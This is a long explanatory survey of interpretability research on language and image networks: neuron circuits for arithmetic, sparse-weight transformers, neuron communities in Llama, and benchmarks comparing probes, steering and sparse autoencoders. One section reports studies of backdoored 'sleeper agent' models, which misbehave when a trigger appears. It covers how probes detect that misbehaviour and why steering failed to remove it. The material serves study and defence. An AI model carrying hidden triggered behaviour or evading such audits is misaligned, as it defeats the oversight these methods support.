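Using distributed alignment search, they found that the model combines the two numbers in layer 18. Activations copied from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying in the other direction turned sums into months. When the model gave the wrong month for problems like "twenty months after October", the copied activations still produced the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases. The model could often add the numbers but then failed to convert the sum to a month.

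The researchers then looked for the neurons that write to the directions they had found. For each neuron in layer 18, they measured the share of its output vector's length that lies in the space representing the sum, and kept neurons above 0.4. A random vector would score about 0.06, because this space has 16 dimensions out of 4,096. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed, and they did most of the work:

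| Neurons set to zero in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| The 28 addition neurons | 24% |
| All except those 28 | 86% |

The model uses nearly all the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. A search that takes much less compute, which multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient, recovered 17 of the 28 neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026).

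The neurons form groups, and each group handles the sum on a circle of its own. On a circle with period 10, every step of one is a turn of 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit share a position. This is where the sum 22 falls on four of the circles:

| Period | Angle | Sums at the same angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27 … |
| 10 | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32 … |
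| 20 | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62 … |

A circle with period 100 could identify any sum below 100 by itself, but 22 and 23 would be only 3.6 degrees apart, whereas they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons that handle odd and even sums, the model shifted some probability to answers that were off by one.

Gating seems to help with the addition. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons depend on one of the numbers mainly through the gate vector and on the other through the input vector. In one neuron, the gate responds when the starting number is a multiple of 5, and the input product responds when the number to be added is one more than a multiple of 5. The neuron multiplies the two, so its activation depends on the combination of numbers.

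Neurons and directions are both needed to explain this addition. The neurons show how the model computes it, but in most groups no single neuron points to the answer. Each neuron adds an arrow to its group's circle, and the sum of the arrows points to the correct angle. The researchers found these neurons only after finding the directions the neurons write to. Someone who started with a list of neuron descriptions might have noticed 28 neurons that respond to various numbers without realising that they add.

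Other researchers have described arithmetic similarly. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises work by Nikankin and colleagues, who see it as a "bag of heuristics" in which many specialised neurons each recognise certain patterns and together produce the answer. The two accounts can overlap, since a neuron that responds to odd sums follows a simple heuristic but is also one part of a general method for adding. The experiments on the shared circles favour a general method in this model, at least for the addition step. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model converts 14 to February, and the method may differ in other models.

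### When other units do better

Some studies of image networks support using units other than neurons. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared the neurons of AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In one of the later layers, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, as much as the 2,782 most variable neurons.

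Principal components could not have done worse than neurons in this comparison, because the top 42 components by definition account for at least as much variance as any other 42 directions. Variance also isn't the same as importance to the network, so Dey and colleagues removed components and neurons in order of variance and measured the damage to accuracy. In most layers, removing principal components did more damage. This test is more informative but still uneven, because removing a top component takes away more of the layer's activity than removing a top neuron.

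They also tested how clear the units were to people. For each unit, 22 participants saw a row of images ordered from one end of the unit's range to the other, and the same images in random order, and had to pick the ordered row. In every layer, the participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons. But a layer has at most as many principal components as neurons, and they are all perpendicular. If the layer contains more concepts than neurons, principal components can't give each concept its own direction either.

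In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, with 481 participants and two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. The units were neurons for half the participants and features from a learned dictionary for the rest. The researchers learned the dictionary with matrix factorisation instead of an autoencoder, partly because factorisation gives more stable results.

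The first version of the test had a flaw. If all the activating images showed fish and the others showed monkeys, a participant could pick the fish without seeing what the unit detected. In the later versions, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from similar categories:

| Test | Neurons | Dictionary items |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, first version | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
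| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Dictionary items became clearer in deeper layers, while neurons showed no reliable trend, so the dictionary's advantage grew with depth. The choice of unit also affected which network looked more interpretable. ResNet50 did better than VGG16 when people judged dictionary items, but the two did equally well when people judged neurons.

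These are the best human data on the question, and the dictionary did better in every comparison. But the method favours the dictionary in one way. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, learned a dictionary of ten items from them, and used the item that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the chosen item will tend to represent only one of them. It will then look clearer than the neuron, even if the network uses the neuron as a whole. Colin and colleagues reduced this concern by checking that the dictionary items affected the network's decisions at least as much as the neurons did. They left dictionaries learned from a whole layer's activations to future research.

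The human studies and the circuit studies also measure different things, and a unit can do well on one measure and not the other. People found dictionary items easier to recognise than neurons, while Arora and colleagues found that neurons were just as good for isolating a computation. The human studies used older image network designs, and Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that the clarity of neurons in late layers depends on the network's design.

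### Training networks to be clean

One could avoid choosing between neurons and features by training a network whose neurons are already easy to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

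Limiting the number of connections should discourage mixing concepts within a neuron, because mixing takes extra connections. In the two-neuron example from the beginning, giving A and B their own neurons takes two connections, while the version turned by 45 degrees takes four because each neuron connects to both concepts. The limit also applies to connections with the residual stream, so even its individual coordinates can become meaningful.

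The researchers trained small models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while keeping the loss below a target, replacing each removed unit's activation with its average. At the same level of performance, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary ones.

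Few parts of a language model have been explained as completely as the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

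Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists, because extra items dilute the average. They tested longer lists on the full model, and it began to fail. Correctly predicting a mistake in the whole model is much better evidence for the explanation than finding a small circuit with a good score.

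The main drawback of sparse models is the compute they need to train and run. Gao and colleagues call them extremely inefficient and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. They also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer, but the results are preliminary. Each bridge also works much like a sparse autoencoder, so an explanation of the ordinary model would again depend on a learned translation.

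### Circuits that fit too easily

A 2026 replication using small models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models mostly have smaller circuits than ordinary ones. But it found that the pruning method used to extract the circuits could produce circuits for things the model doesn't do.

One task was to continue a sentence with "he" after a man's name and "she" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 10 units. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit, this time of about 30 units, that gave these answers more than 95% of the time.

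This is possible because removing units changes the combined effect of the rest. Suppose two units push the model towards "when" by +5 and −5, and so cancel out. Removing the second leaves a net push of +5 that never occurs in the full model. With thousands of units to choose from, an optimiser can find combinations like this for many tasks. The nonsense circuit did need about three times as many units as the real one, so small size is still some evidence that a circuit is real, though weaker than it looks.

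Some units also changed roles after pruning. One separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. Every example used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many pruning runs found only this shortcut, which fails when both people are men or both are women. The full model got 81% of such cases right, so it can't have relied on the shortcut.

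These results count against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. The replication mostly set removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits are probably less vulnerable, because they ranked neurons by estimated effect instead of searching for the combination with the best score. But they also set everything outside the circuit to its average at once, so some of the same cancellations could occur. A harder test would remove random subsets of the units outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible. If those units don't matter, the model's answer should stay the same whichever of them are removed.

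## From understood parts to a whole model

A circuit that chooses between "is" and "are" explains one small skill out of the huge number a language model has. Some researchers hope to explain much more. Cammarata thinks people can now read most of a model's neurons and so study the network directly. Tigges and colleagues call neurons "predictable units of computation", partly because one model's loss barely rose when they removed its weak activations. If they are right about nearly every neuron, researchers would have several hundred thousand good descriptions but would still have to work out how the neurons together produce the model's behaviour.

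### A chip that people already understood

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's early games console used a nearly identical one. The 6502 has 3,510 transistors, all of the same type. Other people had already photographed it under a microscope, traced every connection and written an exact simulation, so Jonas and Kording knew what each part did and how it was connected. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

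"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the rest stopped only some of the games, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". These transistors help with simple operations such as adding binary digits, and none of them is specialised for a game.

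Jonas and Kording also measured tuning, as Hubel and Wiesel had done with cells in cats. They compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting it. Their activity probably depended on the stage of the game, which also affects the picture.

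Analyzing many transistors together worked only slightly better. When Jonas and Kording reduced the whole chip's activity to six components, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables in the chip, but finding them explains little about how it processes information.

All these methods missed the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, and saves the result. This explanation hardly mentions transistors, although the arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. According to Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, scientists have a fairly satisfying account of how a single neuron works, but they don't know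 what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

The comparison with language models is imperfect. A good description of a neuron tells us more than a description of a transistor, because a neuron can have a subject matter, such as the particular name that the "John" neuron promotes. Jonas and Kording also studied only how the games start up. They say removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as a single sum. Interpretability researchers can do this with a language model, which is how they found the 28 addition neurons in Llama. The study is therefore a warning about particular methods, mainly looking for what a part responds to and deleting parts one by one. Engineers do explain the chip by its parts once they have grouped them correctly, so the study doesn't rule out explaining a whole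 by its parts.

### A short recipe and a long result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) anticipated Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry that a trained network may have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. They think the rules for playing Go well have a long tail, so however many someone learns, the rest still contain a lot of useful information.

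Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that recognise objects to resemble Go, because so much knowledge of the world is arbitrary. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but nobody could work this out from general principles. The code that defines and trains a network can be under 100 lines long, while the trained network has millions of weights. They conclude that, for now, people understand networks best through the architecture, the training objective and the learning rule.

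This argument is also a problem for people who, like Anderson, expect large systems to have their own laws. A gas can be described simply by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording point out that each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole past. The same is true of neurons in a trained network, so a higher-level explanation may still be long.

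*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) takes a more optimistic view. Only certain sets of weights let a network perform well, so they may have essential properties that someone could describe compactly. But the training data are not compact, and the review raises the question of whether an explanation of vision will always have to include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

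The training recipe explains well why networks can learn to recognise cats, but it explains little about why a particular network mistook a particular cat for a dog. Copies trained from different random initial weights can make different mistakes, and the only way to determine a particular model's mistakes from the recipe is to run the training.

Something can also be readable even if it can't be shortened. Nobody could reduce an encyclopedia to a page without losing most of it, but anyone can look up a single entry. Lillicrap and Kording say that compactness has so far been necessary for what they would call meaningful understanding. But the Dallas prompt showed that a single answer can have a short explanation even if the whole network doesn't.

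*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* considers the related worry that faithful explanations become too complex to use as systems grow. It replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is a good reason to expect experiments on networks to be easier than experiments on brains. But the 6502 chip is also closed, deterministic and man-made, and the standard methods still failed on it. People also designed every part of the chip, but only the training process and overall structure of a network.

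### Finding neurons that work together

If a language model is like an encyclopedia, its neurons should form groups that researchers can study separately. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for such groups, which they call communities, without deciding in advance what the groups should do.

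They ran ten million prompts through the model, half of them from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical texts, with some smaller sources added. At the last token of each prompt they scored every neuron by

score = | activation × slope of ln P |

where P is the probability of the model's favourite next token, and the slope measures how fast ln P changes with the neuron's activation. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

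Then the researchers connected pairs of neurons that appeared together in these lists much more often than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because two unrelated neurons will often appear together if both are important on many prompts. They used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities, ran it at six settings from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were among the most important on more than a fifth of prompts.

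Neurons that appear together may still not do anything together, so the researchers tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They measured how far an intervention changed the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(w) ln( p(w) / q(w) )

where p(w) is the normal probability of next token w, q(w) is its probability after the intervention, and the sum covers all tokens. When D is 0.7, the altered model typically gives the tokens that the normal model expected about half their usual probability. When D is 0.2, it gives them about 18% less.

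A community explains a set of layers on a given prompt if it passes three tests there:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | D of at least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | D of at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | D of at most 0.2 |

Requiring layer necessity rules out trivial findings of sufficiency. If a set of layers hardly matters for a prompt, one can remove nearly everything in them without changing the prediction, so any community would look sufficient.

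### Six neurons for "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". The model normally continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but it predicts "crucial" without the community.

The community has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Removing the six gave a median D of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The six layers have 86,016 neurons in total, but when the researchers kept only the community and four always-on neurons, the median D was just 0.053. The community is also specific to this job, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the tests ended in the article "an".

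To see how the six divide the work, the researchers removed every possible combination of them on 100 prompts. All the other neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, stayed at zero:

| Neurons removed from the six | Average D |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
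| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the effect on its own, but the others can compensate if it is removed. The researchers call this "redundant voting". Someone who removed the neurons one by one, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors, would conclude that none of the six matters.

Other communities are less robust to the removal of neurons. One copies a name from earlier in the prompt, such as the file name "Delta.exe" in a text about malware. Removing a single neuron from it raised D from 0.05 to 7.37. A list of individual neurons and their descriptions wouldn't show whether a community is robust to such removals.

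### One prompt in ten

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities. Some detect plural endings, close brackets or help with multiplication. One of them makes the model less likely to write "fraction". Together, they explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts. The figure falls when a single community has to explain more layers:

| Layers that one community must explain | Share of prompts |
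|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 3.3% |

Some of this coverage may not come from neurons working together. In a smaller run, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Some single neurons have a large effect whatever community they are in, which might explain part of the shuffled communities' coverage.

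The communities also mostly perform fairly simple functions. A language model sorted the communities found at one of the six settings by their function. Those for common phrases accounted for 31% of the prompts the communities covered, and those that suppress or adjust particular words accounted for another 20%. Retrieving facts, copying and calculating, which many people would most like to understand, accounted for only 2.9% of the covered prompts, or less than 0.2% of all prompts.

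Even a covered prompt is only partly explained. The community may account for one layer out of 32, while the rest of the model runs normally and may do most of the computation. The researchers also changed neurons only at the last token, so with "2+5=", for example, the method can't find any neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at earlier positions. It doesn't test attention either. A prompt can also count as covered without anybody knowing how the community does its job, because the tests show only which neurons matter. We have a good idea of what the "an" community does, but we don't know how the early neurons affect the later ones.

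However, the true coverage could be higher than 10.3%, because the method can miss a community if too few of the ten million prompts use it, and at each setting the clustering algorithm puts every neuron in only one community, even if it belongs in several. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers picked the important neurons. When they ranked neurons by activation strength and ignored the slope, coverage was about 2.7%, slightly worse than for the shuffled communities. As with BERT's knowledge neurons, strong activation is a poor guide to which neurons matter for a particular prediction.

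### More neurons per token

The amount of material to explain also grows with the model. As inneratom-ai found, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of ordinary, dense models:

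| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers may be too high. The group kept the neurons with the strongest activations, and Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that other selection methods would work better. Larger models also start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute error. But in Gemma the number grows twentyfold, so the trend there would disappear only if it were very sensitive to these choices.

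286,000 neurons are too many for a person to work through. If each had a ten-word description, reading them at 250 words per minute would take about 190 hours, and that would cover only one token. The reader would also have to consider how the neurons interact, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

An AI could easily read the descriptions, and writing them isn't the main obstacle either. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Choi and colleagues reported in 2024 that descriptions for Llama cost less than five cents per neuron. At that price, describing every neuron in the Gemma model would cost under $67,000. But a person would then rely on the AI's summary, and if Lillicrap and Kording are right about the long tail, a short summary will leave out a lot. People could still check the summary by testing its predictions, for example by asking the AI what the model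 will do after a particular change and then making the change.

Most questions don't require the whole list, though. The 2.9% limit requires the remaining neurons to preserve nearly everything about the model's predictions on average. Someone who only wants to know why the model wrote "essential" instead of "crucial" can start with six neurons. The growing numbers are a much bigger problem for someone who wants to rule something out, such as a hidden condition under which the model behaves differently, because they can't ignore the other neurons.

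### How errors compound

Long explanations have another problem, because small errors in each step can add up to a large error in the whole. Let the fidelity of a step be the share of inputs on which our description of it gives the right result. If an explanation has n steps in a row, each with fidelity f, if the errors are independent, and if a single error ruins the answer, then

fidelity of the whole explanation = fⁿ

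If an explanation has ten steps, and each is right on 95% of inputs, the whole explanation would be right on only about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). This assumes that the steps fail independently and that one wrong step makes the whole explanation wrong.

| Steps | Each step 95% right | Each step 99% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

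For a ten-step explanation to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Researchers seldom report scores that high for descriptions of neurons or features. Most of their scores aren't probabilities of being right, so multiplying them gives only a rough guide to the accuracy of the whole explanation. Still, the way errors can add up over many steps is a reason not to be too impressed by a score of 0.9 for one part.

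The errors may well not be independent. The whole explanation is right 95% of the time if all ten descriptions fail on the same inputs, but only 50% of the time if no two fail on the same input. Shared failures seem likely, since the same AI model may have written all the descriptions from the same kind of text. Shared failures raise the average accuracy but concentrate the errors on unusual inputs, where people may most need the explanation.

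Redundancy can help a lot. Suppose three neurons do each step, the majority determines the result, and we are right about each neuron 95% of the time, with independent errors. Then we are right about the majority 99.3% of the time, and about all ten steps 93% of the time instead of 60%. The "an" community works somewhat like this, so a bad description of one of its neurons would probably do little harm. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, which suggests that redundancy partly protects facts too. In the copying community, however, a bad description of the critical neuron could ruin the explanation.

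Errors can also average out when a model sums its neurons' outputs. If 100 neurons contribute equally and each of our estimates is off by about 20% in a random direction, the total is off by only about 2%. But if every estimate is 20% too high, the total is also 20% too high.

Independence is hard to check. Jonas and Kording found that most pairs of transistors in their chip were almost uncorrelated, but treating the transistors as independent failed badly when they looked at 64 of them together. To evaluate a ten-step explanation, researchers should therefore test all ten steps at once, by putting the predicted values into the model together and checking whether its answer stays the same.

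### Less than 0.01%

In his objection to Cammarata's essay, Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither source defines it.

The number depends almost entirely on what one counts. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles in one model have a single main function. Shilov and colleagues found that, by their measure, a small group of neurons explains at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts. The coverage figures for one, four and twelve layers imply that a single community explains between 0.6 and 1.6 of Llama's 32 layers on the average prompt, or between 2% and 5% of all combinations of a prompt and a layer. These figures are for smaller models than Hilton had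 in mind, but even a much lower figure for the best models could be above 0.01%.

A stricter definition could use Bushnaq's idea of converting errors into compute. Researchers would run their whole explanation as a program in place of the model. If the program predicted text only as well as a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the original's compute, they would have understood 0.01% of the original model. Hilton's estimate seems plausible by this standard, because nearly all the explanations researchers have found work only when the rest of the model is also running.

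The 90% and 0.01% figures can both be right, because someone could have a good label for nearly every part of a model and still be unable to reproduce more than a tiny part of what it does. Since Hilton's figure isn't defined, it is best taken as a vivid way of saying that the field has a very long way to go. The coverage results support that view.

### Easy texts and hard texts

These percentages also depend on the texts used to measure them. testingthewaters argues that this matters because an original aim of interpretability was to anticipate problems nobody has seen yet. A theory of a model therefore has to predict what the model does in new situations, and success on familiar text is weak evidence that it can.

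One simple test, suggested by testingthewaters, is whether an explanation tells us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. The explanation of the "an" community does badly, because anyone who reads a prompt ending in "an" can predict that the next word will start with a vowel sound. The explanation of the community that suppresses "fraction" does better, because nobody would guess from a prompt that the model would otherwise overuse this word.

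A harder test would use a small imaginary world with random rules. The model sees a list of observations that reveal only part of what is happening, and has to predict the next one. Because the rules are new, no neuron can encode them from training, so the model has to work them out from the prompt. A description based on web pages might explain little about how it does this.

Shilov and colleagues tested their communities on different prompts from the same mix of sources they had used to find them. They also note that their method finds frequent behaviours more easily. Both are reasonable for a first search, but the coverage may not hold for unusual text.

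As with the waterfall detector, an average can hide a serious failure on rare inputs. Suppose an explanation is right on 95% of ordinary prompts and 20% of strange ones, and one prompt in 1,000 is strange. It will be right 94.9% of the time overall, but 57.5% of the time on a test set in which half the prompts are strange.

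## Which level works for detecting, steering and auditing behaviour

An incomplete explanation can still be good enough for practical tasks. A company that runs a chatbot may want to detect requests for help with weapons, make the model flatter its users less, or check whether a downloaded model contains a hidden flaw. Researchers have tried using neurons, learned features and whole-layer directions for tasks like these. When they compared these approaches with methods that don't look inside the model, the simplest methods often worked best.

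### Five hundred concepts

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which used two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts for each setting. In the detection test, a method scores every text for a concept. Its AUC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the method has to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appears (c), whether the answer still does what the user asked (r) and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

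score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

or zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores nothing, so a method can't win by making the model babble about the concept.

These are some of the averages:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1, the team's own method) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
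| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | – |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It needs labelled examples but almost no computation, and it beat the SAE features at both tasks.

The SAE features should have had an advantage, because the researchers took the 500 concepts from those features' labels. But many of the labels were poor. When the researchers used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose to about 0.91, so poor labelling explains much of the SAEs' failure at detection. Even then, the SAEs only matched word counting, which involves no interpretability.

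### A good detector can be a bad lever

The linear probe in this table tied for first at detection and came last at steering. This is probably partly because a probe's weights both point towards the concept and cancel out whatever else is mixed in with it. Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain recordings in 2014.

Suppose one unit holds harmfulness plus formality, and another holds formality alone:

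unit 1 = H + F, unit 2 = F

The perfect probe for harmfulness is unit 1 − unit 2, with weights (1, −1). Steering one step along these weights raises unit 1 by 1 and lowers unit 2 by 1. For later layers that read harmfulness (H) as unit 1 − unit 2 and formality (F) as unit 2, harmfulness rises by 2 and formality falls by 1, although we meant to change only harmfulness. If the harmful and harmless texts are equally formal, the difference in means is (1, 0), and a step along it raises harmfulness by 1 and leaves formality unchanged.

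There is a similar gap between detecting and steering backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its input. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) built a direction from a few generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. This direction detected when Anthropic's backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues built the same kind of direction for 16 other backdoored models and tried to switch the backdoors off by steering along it, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone worried about a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

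This experiment was small, and it used different models, so the direction may not have been a good detector in them. But without the random directions for comparison, a few chance successes could have looked like a working method.

### Probes made of learned features

AxBench gave its methods labelled examples of easy concepts. Supporters of SAEs had expected learned features to help most in harder conditions, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to fit coincidental patterns in the training data.

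In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, which they made difficult with few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts. SAE probes won on some tasks, but a method with no real advantage will also win sometimes. So for each task the researchers used validation data to choose the method, once from a toolkit that included SAE probes and once from a toolkit without them. Adding the SAE probes brought no consistent improvement.

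Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at uses where SAEs had seemed promising, such as spotting bad labels in a dataset, and got similar results with simpler tools. Several of them had worked on SAEs, and Kantamneni later co-developed the autoencoders that use sentences to describe activations.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features could detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, and they did well on similar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only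 about half of the gap.

The autoencoder had discarded information that the task needed. The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and these were significantly worse on unfamiliar requests too, even though they weren't limited to 20 features. The 20-feature limit therefore doesn't fully explain the result, although it could make a probe miss new kinds of harm. "Harmful intent" may be a loose family of things like poisons, fraud and stalking, each with its own feature. Twenty features chosen on familiar requests would then miss a new kind, while a probe that uses the whole layer might pick up something they share.

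### What SAE researchers say in reply

Some defenders of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) say the critics steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov separate features that describe the input from features that affect the output, and find that the same feature rarely does both well. A feature that is active on texts about cooking may do little to make a model write about cooking. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold. A threefold improvement on AxBench would raise the SAE score to about 0.5, close to the trained vector but well short of prompting. A later reply to AxBench is called *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*.

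In a 2026 note they present as preliminary, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic reach the related conclusion that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. OpenAI researchers have also selected features by a causal method, using several continuations of the same text, some of which show an unwanted behaviour. They estimate each SAE feature's effect on each continuation from its activation and the local slope, and keep the features whose effects differ most between continuations with and without the behaviour. They then test the selection separately by steering with those features and grading new continuations.

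All of these replies use more than a feature's label to select it. They make a decent case that AxBench underrated SAEs for steering, but having to measure effects to find the right feature removes some of the convenience that a labelled dictionary was supposed to offer.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng and colleagues accept the benchmark results but defend SAEs as a tool for discovery. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe, but nobody can collect examples of a problem they haven't thought of. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind came to much the same view. They credit SAEs with finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with extracting a hidden goal from a model. But they reduced their work on SAEs because they thought the benefits didn't justify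 the field's level of investment.

This division of labour seems right, and it explains why benchmarks of known concepts put SAEs at a disadvantage. A benchmark of unknown concepts would be fairer, but it is harder to build because someone has to know the answers to score it.

A benchmark of unknown concepts would be fairer to them but harder to build, because whoever scores it has to know the answers.

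### Neurons without labels

A model's own neurons can also serve as ready-made tools for detecting and steering behaviour. Shone and Dunlap tested them in open models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose each neuron without labelled examples, using the passages that activated it most, an automatic description, and the words that the Jacobian lens reads from its output vector.

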